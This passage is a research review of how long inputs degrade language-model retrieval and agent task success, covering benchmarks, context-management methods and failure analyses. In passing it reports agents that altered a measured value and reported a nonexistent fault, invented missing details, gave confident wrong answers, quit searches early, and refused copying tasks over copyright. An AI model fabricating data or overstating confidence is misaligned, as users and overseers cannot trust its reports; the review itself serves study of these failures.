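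When unsure, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 also tended to say they could find no answer, while GPT models often gave a confident wrong one. An accuracy score counts both as errors, but someone monitoring the output can act only on the stated failure, because a confident wrong answer looks just like a right one.

All 18 models did better when Hong and colleagues shuffled the haystack's sentences into random order than when they left the essays intact, even though the number of tokens was the same. The researchers say they don't know why. A needle may stand out less in coherent text, but the reverse would have been just as plausible a guess.

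They also ran a more realistic test with 306 questions about a user's past chats. Each model answered once from the full history, about 113,000 tokens, and once from only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. Letting the models reason before answering improved both scores but didn't close the gap. Because the test compared only two lengths, it shows that performance fell with the longer input but not whether the decline was gradual or sudden.

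The repeated-words task is more useful for seeing how performance declines with length. The model has to copy exactly a string of 25 to 10,000 words, such as "apple" repeated many times with a single "apples" somewhere in it. Hong and colleagues scored each copy by how many edits would turn it into the original, relative to its length, with fewer edits giving a higher score. If a model made mistakes at a constant rate per word, the score would stay level as the string grew. It fell for every model, so either mistakes became more frequent or one mistake threw off the rest of the copy.

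Performance fell unevenly. GPT-4 Turbo wrote too many words for strings of 50 to 250 words, did best at around 500, and wrote too few beyond that. Gemini 2.5 Pro began to produce random characters at 500 to 750 words. Qwen3-8B coped until about 5,000 words and then, in one case, wrote several sentences about needing a break and going to the beach. Claude Opus 4 declined 2.89% of the tasks, sometimes citing possible copyright infringement. Hong and colleagues excluded such refusals from the scores, so the curves slightly overstate how often a user would get a usable copy.

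In this task, unlike the others, the output grows with the input. That makes it a little more like an agent's work, where the model also reads what it has already written. But it means the result doesn't isolate the effect of reading a long input.

### When the model can find everything

All these results may simply reflect the model's failure to find the fact. Du and colleagues checked for this in their filler-text experiment by having the models recite the facts in each problem as well as solve it. With essays between the facts and the question, accuracy fell even where recitation stayed nearly perfect, and much of the drop came within the first 7,000 tokens.

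To rule out other causes, they then filled the gap with blank spaces instead of essays, which left almost nothing to distract the model. With 30,000 spaces, Llama-3.1-8B still did 48% worse at adding three numbers from a list, and Mistral 7B did 30% worse at maths problems. In one example, the problem stated that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. After 25,000 spaces, the model correctly worked out that x2 is 100, but three lines later it concluded that it couldn't find x3 because x2 was unknown.

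Next they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy still fell from 97% to 47% on the adding task and from 86.1% to 66.5% on maths. Dilution can't have caused these drops, because the masked tokens took no attention away from the facts. The remaining explanation is distance, since the position encoding still places the question 30,000 tokens after the facts.

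Du and colleagues also put the spaces before the problem, with the facts right next to the question. Accuracy fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. Distance can't explain this drop, but the spaces were no longer masked and could take attention from the facts. No single experiment removed both factors. The conclusion that length alone does harm is right in the practical sense that adding blank text makes these models less accurate. But "length" here covers both the number of tokens the model can attend to and the distance between the relevant tokens, and either one seems to be enough to lower accuracy.

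The declines were uneven. With masked filler, Llama lost 11 points on the adding task at 3,750 tokens, 35 at 7,500, 24 at 15,000 and 50 at 30,000. Larger commercial models held up much better in the version with blank spaces. GPT-4o got every sum right at every length, and on maths it lost 7 points at both 7,500 and 30,000 tokens. Gemini 2.0 scored 6 to 9 points higher on maths with the spaces than without them. The effect therefore appears in some cases but not all, and the clearest evidence for it comes from two small open models.

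If long inputs cause the drop in accuracy, shortening them should help. Du and colleagues had Mistral recite the relevant facts, then solve the problem in a new, short prompt containing only the recitation. On maths problems with 26,250 tokens of filler, its accuracy rose from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it scored with no filler. This resembles compaction with a summary that leaves nothing out. It depends on the model finding the right facts to recite, which the experiment made easy by putting them in one block at the very start.

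*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) argues the opposite. It adapts NoLiMa's needles to inputs of up to a million characters, or roughly 250,000 tokens, and requires each model to cite the sentence that supports its answer. A wrong answer with the right citation suggests that the model failed at reasoning, while a wrong citation suggests that it failed at retrieval. These findings don't necessarily contradict those of Du and colleagues, who chose tasks in which retrieval could hardly fail. NoLiMa's needles are designed to be hard to find, so retrieval is likely to fail first. An agent searching a mailbox probably faces a task closer to NoLiMa's.

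### Scores at up to a million tokens

Most of the models discussed so far are a year or more old, and newer ones are much better at retrieval. AI companies now commonly report results on MRCR v2 (multi-round coreference resolution). The input is a long chat in which the user makes several very similar requests, and the model has to return the response to a particular one. The eight-needle version has eight such requests, so the model might have to reproduce the fifth of eight poems on the same subject. Finding the subject isn't enough to identify the right poem, because the other seven share it.

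OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on inputs of 512,000 to a million. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% and 73.8% on the same ranges. The older model's score fell by nearly 18 points from the shorter range to the longer one, while the newer model's fell by less than 4. A prediction based on the older model's results would have greatly overestimated the newer model's decline.

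These are best-case figures, because OpenAI reports the highest score from any effort setting, which users choose to control how much the model reasons. Its table has no MRCR scores for Claude or Gemini. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) warns that combining figures from different companies is risky. OpenAI's official scores for earlier models came from its extra-high reasoning setting, and testers elsewhere may have used a different one.

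Newer models don't always do better. The website CodingFleet lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 76% on the eight-needle test at a million tokens and its successor, Opus 4.7, at 32.2%. It attributes the drop to "calibration reasons" without explaining them. If that means the newer model more often declines to answer, the drop may be a poor measure of its ability to find information, but a user who needs the answer still doesn't get it. In 2025, Chroma found a smaller reversal on the repeated-words task, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the newer Claude models at every length up to its output limit. Companies should therefore retest before switching to a newer version of a model.

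Rankings can also flip between two tests that sound similar. CodingFleet's figures for a million tokens include another eight-needle test, NIAH-2, in which Gemini 3 Deep Think led with 89% and GPT-5.5 scored 74%. On the eight-needle MRCR v2, GPT-5.5 again scored 74%, but Gemini scored 26.3%. The figures come from different testers, so different settings may explain some of Gemini's 63-point drop, but probably not all of it.

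Retrieval is also only part of what people want from a long input. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* has models reason over long, fragmented medical records, as a professional does when reviewing an insurance claim. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best pass rate, at 43.9%. GPT-6 Astra passes 41.7%, compared with its 96.3% on MRCR. The published pass rates don't include a short version of the same cases, so it's unclear whether the models fail because the records are long or because medical claims are hard.

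### Whether an effective length carries over

To be useful as a fixed threshold, an effective length measured on one test should hold at least roughly on another. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports results for two small open models on NoLiMa and on a question-answering task from RULER, at the same lengths.

| Model and test | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
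|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, question answering | 86.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, question answering | 85.2% | 80.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 4.0% | not tested |

Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B perform almost equally well on question answering. If effective length is the longest input at which a model keeps at least 85% of its score at 4,000 tokens, both have an effective length of 32,000 tokens. On NoLiMa, the same rule gives 8,000 tokens for Qwen2.5-7B and 4,000 for Qwen3-4B, and at 32,000 tokens Qwen2.5-7B is four times as accurate as Qwen3-4B. A team that chose between them using only the question-answering results would not have seen this difference.

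Effective length can also fail to reflect an improvement. The paper's remedy, which adjusts the position encoding to suit the question, raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on NoLiMa from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000 tokens and from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens. The effective length stayed at 8,000 tokens, even though the model was more accurate at every length, because the threshold rises with the short-input score.

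An effective length therefore applies only to one model on one test under one rule. It can still be useful to someone whose task closely resembles the test. As a general token limit for an agent, it could be wrong by a factor of about 30, as with Llama 3.1 70B, and it could be either too high or too low.

These tests are good at isolating a cause. Liu and colleagues changed only the order of the passages, and Du and colleagues added only blank space, which leaves little doubt about what lowered the scores. Experiments with agents rarely isolate a cause this well. Even in LOCA-bench, which keeps the task fixed and increases the amount of material behind it, the agent can still take more steps.

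That control limits the model to a single answer. The model doesn't have to decide what to look up, reads nothing it wrote earlier (except when copying words), and has no chance to correct itself. This makes it hard to predict from the score how a run will go. Suppose a model finds the right fact 96% of the time, and a run needs 45 lookups. If every miss is final and the misses are independent, the model finds all 45 facts about 16% of the time. If it notices each miss and gets one more independent try, that rises to about 93%, even though its score on a single-answer test is the same.

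## Experiments that enlarge the context of a fixed agent task

To see how context length affects agents, researchers repeat the same request while adding material to the files and services the agents have to search. They also remove text that an agent has accumulated and observe how its behavior changes.

### The same request at seven sizes

Zeng and colleagues built LOCA-bench from 15 office tasks. Besides the exam spreadsheet, these include finding low stock in an online shop and spotting abnormal readings from factory sensors. The researchers replaced the real services with local databases that they could fill with any amount of material. They measured the size of an environment by having a script read everything the agent would need and counting the tokens. They used seven sizes, with five versions of each task at each size, so every model made 75 runs per size. A run passed only if a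 program found that the final files and records matched the correct ones.

All the models ran in the same plain ReAct loop of reasoning, tool call and result. The table shows the percentage of runs that passed at each environment size (in tokens).

| Model | Context window | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 96,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200,000 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 45.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
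| GPT-5.2 | 400,000 | 72.0 | 70.7 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 44.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050,000 | 64.0 | 57.3 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130,000 | 78.7 | 80.0 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 16.0 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 200,000 | 69.3 | 62.7 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 22.7 | 20.0 | 5.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 200,000 | 76.0 | 69.3 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 14.7 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 260,000 | 74.7 | 56.0 | 38.7 | 25.3 | 13.3 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

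Every model did far worse in the largest environment than in the smallest. Opus 4.5 was 24 points ahead of GPT-5.2 at 8,000 tokens but behind it at 128,000 and 256,000. At the largest size, Opus passed 11 runs and GPT-5.2 passed 16, a difference that could be chance, but chance can't explain the loss of a 24-point lead. (The paper prints an average of 68.1% for Opus 4.5, but its seven scores average 60.5%.)

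Early losses were often a poor predictor of later ones. Between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 each lost 12 points, an average of six per doubling. Extending that trend would predict scores of 66% for Opus 4.5 and 42% for GPT-5.2 at 256,000 tokens, but they scored 14.7% and 21.3%. Kimi-K2 declined more regularly. It lost about 18 points in each of its first two doublings, and extending that trend predicts its scores at 64,000 and 128,000 tokens to within about five points. The largest drop came in the first doubling for Kimi-K2, between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens for Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and in the last doubling for GPT-5.2.

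### How agents failed in large environments

Zeng and colleagues describe four kinds of failure that they rarely saw in small environments. In the exam task, an agent reasoned poorly when it had to combine sources. It used the dates on the course website but ignored those in the emails, so its schedule was incomplete. Agents also followed instructions less carefully. One was told to keep a file's column names but changed "A_conversion %" to "A_conversion_pct", and the run failed even though the numbers were right.

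Some agents stopped exploring too soon. One fetched the first 100 products from a shop that had more than 200, found no match, and finished without checking the rest. Others altered facts they had already found. After reading a vibration level of 1.61 for one machine, an agent typed 2.46 into its own code and reported a fault that didn't exist. A simple program could detect the unchecked products much more easily than the altered number.

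The amount that agents read also suggests that they explored too little. In environments of up to 96,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 read roughly as much text as the environment contained. In the 256,000-token environment, it read 125,000 tokens on average, less than half the environment's size. MiniMax-M2.1 read 81,000 tokens in the 128,000-token environment but only 53,000 in the 256,000-token one.

### Window limits and extra work

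At the largest environment sizes, some models also exceeded their context windows and lost their oldest text. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the smallest window, at 130,000 tokens. Its score fell from 45.3% to 16.0% as its average run grew from 130,000 tokens to 254,000. Opus 4.5's average run exceeded its window in the two largest environments. Lost text can't explain the whole decline, because GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi-K2 also declined steeply, even though their average runs fit easily within their windows at every size.

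LOCA-bench also can't separate the effect of more text from that of more work. *ProgramDistill* (2026) shows how much the work itself can matter. Its tasks involve restoring parts of web apps and range in depth from 1 to 8. From the shallowest tasks to the deepest, the median context at each step grew from 47,500 tokens to 107,500, while the average score fell from 83.4% to 23.1%. Most of the growth in context came by depth 4, but scores kept falling after that. Deeper tasks were also harder among runs with similar context lengths. Within a single task, runs with longer contexts did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.11.

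*AgentCE-Bench* (2026) lets testers adjust the amount of work and the number of misleading options separately. Increasing either one lowered performance across 13 models and six domains.

### Results for later models

Newer models can do much better in large environments. LLM Stats' *LOCA-Bench (256k)* lists MiniMax M3, released in June 2026, at 49.3% with 256,000 tokens. MiniMax ran the test itself, using the official code and the plain loop. Its earlier model, M2.1, scored 5.3% at that size, and no model in the original study scored above 21.3%. M3 has a million-token window, so it was less likely to lose its early text. But a score at one size doesn't show how steeply M3 declines.

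Changing the software around a model can also reduce how much performance declines as context grows. *Beyond Memory* (2026) tested three models on LOCA-bench at environment sizes from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. With the full history in context, success generally fell as the environment grew. Compressing the history whenever it passed a fixed length made the decline more gradual. A third method had the agent keep a description of the current situation and the requirements it had yet to meet. With this method, success stayed broadly stable from 96,000 to 256,000 tokens, where it was 10.7 to 16 points above the best alternative.

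### Search agents that stop too soon

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, studied how agents behave as a search gets longer. They ran four open-weight models on three sets of search questions, usually five times per question, with a limit of 100 turns. One question asks for an aircraft's serial number from clues such as its type's top speed and a flight record. A separate model classified how each run ended: with a confident answer, with an answer and stated doubts, by giving up, or with no answer because the run hit a limit. On 300 runs, its labels matched human experts' labels 98.7% of the time.

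On BrowseComp, the hardest set, GLM-4.7 answered 33.8% of questions correctly. It gave up on 38.6%, gave wrong answers with stated doubts on 19.6%, and gave confident wrong answers on 8.0%. No run reached a limit, and the average run used about 67,000 tokens of a 200,000-token window. A year earlier, *Lost in the Maze* (2025) found that search agents failed on more than half of BrowseComp questions, mostly because they ran out of context.

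Xia and colleagues group giving up and doubtful wrong answers as inconclusive search failures. The proportion of each depended on the model. MiniMax-M2.5, for example, gave up on 5.2% of BrowseComp questions and gave doubtful wrong answers to 48.2%.

Accuracy fell sharply as runs got longer, but harder questions also take longer to search, so this alone is weak evidence that length caused the drop. Inconclusive failures were also common on questions that a model usually answered correctly, so lack of ability doesn't fully explain them. Telling GLM-4.7 to continue searching, up to twice per run, reduced its inconclusive failures on BrowseComp only from 58.2% to 57.8%.

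### Removing part of the context

Xia and colleagues tested the effect of accumulated text directly in the first version of their paper, but left the experiment out of the revised version. They removed old tool results, old reasoning or all earlier context, always keeping the latest three turns. Removing all earlier context nearly eliminated inconclusive failures, but many more runs ended without any answer, probably because the agent no longer had a record of what it had already tried.

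Removing only the reasoning made runs longer. On BrowseComp, Qwen3.5's average context grew from 57,800 to 71,700 tokens, and its average number of turns rose from 22 to 28 because it had to repeat lost work. Yet across models and question sets, inconclusive failures became less common overall, the opposite of what should happen if length alone caused them.

A record of failed attempts may hurt performance more than length itself does. Xia and colleagues used a judge model to label each step as "struggling" if it showed repeated failure or no progress, and called the share of such steps the struggle score. Among runs of similar length, those with higher scores generally had more inconclusive failures. Length also mattered, because longer runs generally had more of these failures than shorter runs with similar scores.

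*The Cost of Failure* (2026) provides stronger causal evidence. It inserted failed actions into an agent's history in ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks, without changing the state of the game. One failed action lowered success by more than 4 points, and three lowered it by more than 8.

However, inserted histories can underestimate the harm from an agent's own experience. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents did a task after the lessons of an earlier one had gone out of date. They succeeded 46% of the time when they had done the earlier task themselves, and 88% of the time when researchers had written it into the history with a step that checked the result. The higher rate was mainly because the agents copied that check.

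The content of the context affects an agent's behavior even when the length is fixed. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) replaced the facts in a summary with irrelevant ones, keeping its size, format and position the same. The agent then looked up more information in all 20 repetitions of the experiment. It did 18% more lookups with the irrelevant summary than with no summary.

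Deleting part of an agent's context can improve its performance. On 80 tasks in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), deleting all past reasoning raised the average score from 0.627 to 0.718. Random deletion of 5%, 10% or 20% raised it to about 0.68 in each case. Most of the gain from deleting all the reasoning came from security and web tasks. Coding scores barely changed when all the reasoning was deleted, but fell with random deletion.

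### Seven ways to manage the context

Xia and colleagues also compared plain ReAct, which keeps the whole context, with seven ways of managing it. Three summarize the history, but at different times. "Discard" drops all tool results except the last when the context reaches a set length. "Keep latest" always keeps the last three turns in full and drops older tool results, and a variant of it adds summaries. FoldAgent lets the main agent hand work to sub-agents that report only their results.

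In the tables below, the first three columns of figures show accuracy in percent, with the average number of tool calls in brackets. The last two columns show the percentage of BrowseComp runs that ended in an inconclusive failure or without an answer.

**Qwen3.5-397B**

| Method | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-Plus | xbench | Mean accuracy | Inconclusive | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReAct | 35.0 (21.7) | 72.0 (14.8) | 56.2 (12.5) | 54.4 | 53.4 | 0.0 |
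| Summary, by tokens | 46.6 (57.7) | 74.5 (68.8) | 56.8 (28.2) | 59.3 | 2.4 | 38.0 |
| Summary, by turns | 46.6 (53.7) | 76.2 (26.2) | 59.4 (26.3) | 60.7 | 1.8 | 38.4 |
| Summary, by struggle | 45.8 (53.4) | 75.5 (26.1) | 56.6 (24.4) | 59.3 | 4.6 | 37.0 |
| Discard | 44.6 (40.8) | 76.3 (21.0) | 60.0 (19.8) | 60.3 | 19.4 | 17.0 |
| Keep latest | 43.8 (40.5) | 78.3 (30.2) | 58.2 (22.8) | 60.1 | 33.8 | 4.2 |
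| Keep latest, with summary | 48.2 (46.8) | 79.3 (30.0) | 61.2 (23.6) | 62.9 | 16.2 | 17.6 |
| FoldAgent | 54.0 (57.4) | 78.7 (44.4) | 62.0 (29.3) | 64.9 | 6.4 | 30.4 |

**GLM-4.7**

| Method | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-Plus | xbench | Mean accuracy | Inconclusive | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReAct | 33.8 (27.7) | 65.6 (15.5) | 56.0 (17.8) | 51.8 | 58.2 | 0.0 |
| Summary, by tokens | 49.0 (62.8) | 74.4 (38.8) | 57.8 (39.7) | 60.4 | 1.4 | 41.6 |
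| Summary, by turns | 44.0 (65.3) | 73.2 (42.2) | 57.4 (42.8) | 58.2 | 0.2 | 48.8 |
| Summary, by struggle | 46.8 (58.6) | 73.7 (41.8) | 60.4 (32.7) | 60.3 | 1.6 | 43.4 |
| Discard | 46.0 (46.3) | 77.2 (20.6) | 55.4 (25.2) | 59.5 | 33.6 | 10.2 |
| Keep latest | 42.0 (50.3) | 80.2 (28.2) | 57.4 (26.1) | 59.9 | 39.0 | 5.8 |
| Keep latest, with summary | 44.6 (50.1) | 79.1 (28.5) | 56.8 (25.2) | 60.2 | 31.0 | 12.8 |
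| FoldAgent | 44.0 (65.8) | 71.2 (33.9) | 57.2 (36.0) | 57.5 | 3.8 | 42.6 |

All seven methods raised mean accuracy for both models, and all used more tool calls. On BrowseComp, the number of calls roughly doubled or more in nearly every case. Xia and colleagues conclude that context management works largely by getting agents to search longer. The 100-turn limit probably lowered the measured benefit, since up to half of the runs with summaries reached it unfinished.

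Running the plain agent several times also allows more searching. The researchers ran it eight times per question, discarded runs in which it gave up or expressed doubt, and chose an answer by vote among the rest. With this filtering, Qwen3.5's accuracy on BrowseComp was 62.3%, compared with 52.7% when the vote included all eight runs. On xbench, where inconclusive failures were less common, plain runs with filtering matched or beat the best context management for the same number of tool calls.

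Of the seven methods, FoldAgent was the best for Qwen3.5 and the worst for GLM-4.7. On BrowseComp, it also raised the newer GLM-5.0 from 44.6% to 60.0%. Xia and colleagues infer that sub-agents suit stronger models. That may be true, but three models are weak evidence, and unaided Qwen3.5 beat unaided GLM-4.7 by only 2.6 points on average. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) compared models with 4 billion to 284 billion parameters and found that the benefit of hiding old results first rises and then falls as the unaided model gets better.

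A summary's usefulness also depends on what it keeps. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) studied agents that repeatedly try to improve a solution. One version kept a short record of each past attempt, 42 on average, and let the agent retrieve the full details. Another merged all older attempts into a single summary of limited size. Both versions did about equally well early on, but the one with the single summary produced fewer improvements later.

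### When to summarize

Two of the three summary methods used fixed thresholds. The token rule summarized at 32,000 tokens, or 96,000 on BrowseComp-Plus, and the turn rule summarized after ten turns. The third method summarized when a judge model labeled at least half of the last ten turns as struggling.

None of the three rules was consistently more accurate than the others. For Qwen3.5, mean accuracy was 59.3% with the token rule, 60.7% with the turn rule and 59.3% with the struggle rule. For GLM-4.7, the figures were 60.4%, 58.2% and 60.3%, in the same order. Accuracy on a single question set typically varied by one to four points between repetitions, so these differences mean little. The struggle rule used the fewest tool calls on average, 35 for Qwen3.5 and 44 for GLM-4.7, compared with 52 and 47 for the token rule. But it needs a second model to evaluate the agent's reasoning, and the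 tool-call counts don't include that extra computation.

Raising the token threshold from 32,000 to 64,000 for Qwen3.5 on BrowseComp mainly changed how runs failed. Accuracy fell only from 46.6% to 45.0%, but inconclusive failures rose from 2.4% to 20.2%, while runs without an answer fell from 38.0% to 16.0%. The higher threshold also reduced tool calls by 16 per run. MiniMax also uses a fixed rule on BrowseComp, discarding the entire history whenever token use passes 64,000, even though M3 has a million-token window.

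A compaction threshold can also be too high to take effect. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) tested three thresholds, running 25 tasks twice at each, with a window of about 56,000 tokens. At 24,000 tokens, compaction ran in 20 of 50 sessions. At 48,000, it ran in only four, because most sessions used up the window during a long stretch of reasoning before compaction could run. Earlier compaction seemed to work better, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

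An agent's recent behavior only weakly predicts whether a particular compaction will do harm. In *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) examined 590 moments at which software had compacted an agent's context. They replayed each moment with the full context and with the summary, then counted failed or repeated calls among the next actions. Their best predictor had an AUROC of 0.66. Using a second replay of the same moment as the predictor gave only 0.72, so chance limits how well any predictor could do. A simpler rule avoided 21% of harmful compactions by skipping 16% of all compactions, which was only slightly better than skipping the same share at random. The data didn't allow a fair comparison with a token limit.

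### The model's share and the software's

LOCA-bench allows a direct comparison between the effects of changing the model and changing the software. The table shows the percentage of runs that passed at 128,000 tokens.

| Software | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 38.7 | 21.3 | 10.7 |
| Delete old tool results | 40.0 | 24.0 | 12.0 |
| Delete old reasoning | 37.3 | 28.0 | 12.0 |
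| Summarize the history | 36.0 | 24.0 | 13.3 |
| Tell the model how much room is left | 41.3 | 33.3 | 4.0 |
| Let the model save notes in files | 44.0 | 30.7 | 8.0 |
| Let the model write code that calls tools | 49.3 | 30.7 | 24.0 |

Code that calls tools helped all three. A short program can go through every page of a shop's catalogue and return only the matching products. This keeps the other products out of the context and prevents the mistake of stopping at the first hundred. Summaries made little difference here, but they helped considerably in Xia and colleagues' searches. A search agent can look up a lost fact again, while an office task, like the chained steps Mittal tested, may depend on details that a shorter history leaves out.

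Zeng and colleagues also tried other software with Opus 4.5, which had scored 34.0% in the plain loop. Anthropic's version of code-based tool calling raised its score to 49.3%, but the company's full agent software lowered it to 26.7%. In some runs with the full agent software, the model launched sub-agents without the tools they needed, filled much of its context and then invented some of the missing details.

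With the plain loop, the best and worst of the seven models were 31 points apart at this size. Changing the software moved Opus 4.5's score by up to 23 points, DeepSeek-V3.2's by 20, GPT-5.2's by 13 and Gemini 3 Flash's by 12. All these ranges are exaggerated because they compare the highest and lowest of several noisy scores. Still, the choice of software affected scores on the same order as the choice of model. Showing the remaining space raised Gemini's score by 12 points but lowered DeepSeek's by almost 7, so software and model don't each account for a fixed share of the differences.

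*Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) also found, in nearly 35,000 runs of coding and terminal tasks, that the same compression policy could perform quite differently with different models. Using fewer tokens didn't always save time. On terminal tasks, some policies cut a Qwen model's token use by about two-thirds but took 20% to 80% longer than no compression.

The software seems to matter most when context space is limited. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) ran one model on the same 169 coding tasks with two sets of software. The difference in score was largest with a window of about 20,000 tokens. With a window of 262,000 tokens, which almost no run filled, the difference was −0.3 points (95% interval −4.5 to 3.9). But the software can still matter when there is plenty of space. GPT-5.2 gained more than ten points on LOCA-bench from code-based tool calling, even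 though its average run used less than half its window.

Software can also improve results only slightly when a model already succeeds almost every time. In *CTXAgent* (2026), Claude Opus succeeded on 98.0% to 98.6% of scored turns with three ways of managing its context, and OpenAI's Sol on 95.3% to 96.5%.

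## Experiments that add steps, turns or standing instructions

LOCA-bench keeps the request fixed and increases the amount of material it draws on. A run also gets longer when the request contains more operations, when the user reveals it over several messages, or when the agent has to follow an initial instruction throughout. These cases allow a more direct test of whether the number of steps or the number of tokens degrades performance, because researchers can put the same work into one message or spread it over many.

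### The same operations in three formats

Mittal analyzed 10,664 runs by nine models on four artificial tasks. In three of them, the model carries out a series of operations: updating account balances, following one variable through many assignments, or editing a short string of characters. In the fourth, the hidden chain, the agent has to inspect each item to learn where the next one is. A program checks every answer.

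Mittal compared three curves for the decline. A geometric curve, the r^H of the compounding theory, fitted best in 28 of the 36 model-task pairs. In the other eight, success held steady and then dropped suddenly. Even where the geometric curve fits best of the three, it can still forecast badly. On a geometric curve, success at 16 links is the square of success at eight. The last column of the table shows that prediction for five of the models on the hidden chain.

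| Model | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links | 16 links, predicted from 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% | 2% |

All the measured percentages are multiples of one-fifteenth, so each probably comes from about 15 runs. Even with so few runs, chance is unlikely to explain why Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B fell so far below the prediction. The one task in which agents chose their own actions is therefore weak evidence for the geometric curve.

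For the other three tasks, Mittal presented the same operations in three formats. The natural format sends one operation per message and shows the model the full history. The compressed format also sends one per message but shows only the recent history and a carried-over state. The padded format puts all the operations in a single message. Each doubling of the number of operations multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 in the natural format, 0.50 in the compressed one and 0.67 in the padded one (logit slopes of −0.44, −0.69 and −0.40). At these rates, a model that succeeded 90% of the time with two operations would succeed 61% of the time with 32 in the natural format and 36% in the compressed one.

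The natural and padded slopes are nearly the same, which suggests that splitting the work into turns doesn't speed up the decline. But the text grows with the operations in both formats, so neither can separate the effect of more steps from that of more tokens. Only the compressed format can, and it also removes the agent's notes on its earlier work. Most of the models are small or old, such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini.

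Mittal's projections for well-known benchmarks, which don't follow from the study's mean reliability, aren't usable as forecasts, because Mittal doesn't explain the calculation.

In 21% of runs, the model produced a reply that the software couldn't read as a valid action, and this happened more often in longer runs. A program can count these failures without knowing the right answer.

### What a shorter history removes

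Removing the wrong part of an agent's history can ruin a run that might otherwise succeed. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 32-character code. This takes 196 tool calls that depend on one another. The tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to carry four large numbers from call to call, and one wrong digit would make the result wrong.

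With one provider, the model finished 34 runs and got 21 right, or 62%. Over 196 calls, that corresponds to a per-step reliability of about 99.75%. Another 71 runs never produced an answer, and counting them all as failures would lower the success rate to 20%. Some of these were development runs that the researchers abandoned, so the true rate is probably somewhere in between.

These runs kept the model's earlier reasoning in the context. When Pai and Xian removed it, the success rate collapsed. When they put the same text back as ordinary messages, outside the channel in which the model writes its reasoning, the model still failed, usually within the first 12 to 24 calls. Context length can't explain the second failure, because the reasoning text was the same as in the original runs.

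*When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* found, by contrast, that deleting past reasoning helped on security and web tasks. An agent on those tasks can often look up the state of its work again, whereas the MD5 numbers exist only in the context.

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, asked agents to write a plan early in each run of ALFWorld, the game of household tasks. They then replayed each run with and without the exchange that contained the plan, and compared the model's internal states before each action. For Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second, on a scale where 0 means the states point in the same direction.

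Both replays include the first action, which the model chose with the plan in view, so the plan can still shape the run through what the agent has already written and done. The pattern therefore looks like rapid forgetting but doesn't establish it. The pattern also didn't hold for Qwen3-32B, where the difference grew during runs.

A separate test, with 150 runs per method, measured how often the agent succeeded when the software cut its history. The agent succeeded in 56.7% of runs with its full history, and in 22.0% when it kept only its general instructions and the four latest messages. The success rate was 20.7% when it also kept the plan, and 24.7% with added reminders of the plan. So losing the plan can't account for most of the drop. The agent had presumably lost track of where it had been and what it had found. A similar loss may explain the steep decline in Mittal's compressed format.

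The shrinking difference might still serve as a warning. In 31 runs that followed their plans poorly, it fell below 0.05 an average of 4.45 steps before the first departure from the plan, and the drop preceded the departure in 74% of those runs. But Mehta and Datta give no comparable figure for runs that kept to their plans. Since the difference shrinks quickly in most Llama runs, the false-alarm rate could be very high.

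### Errors that breed errors

The fall in step accuracy over Mittal's long runs could simply reflect uncorrected early mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* avoids this problem by scoring each turn separately. The model receives a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with numbers. On each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

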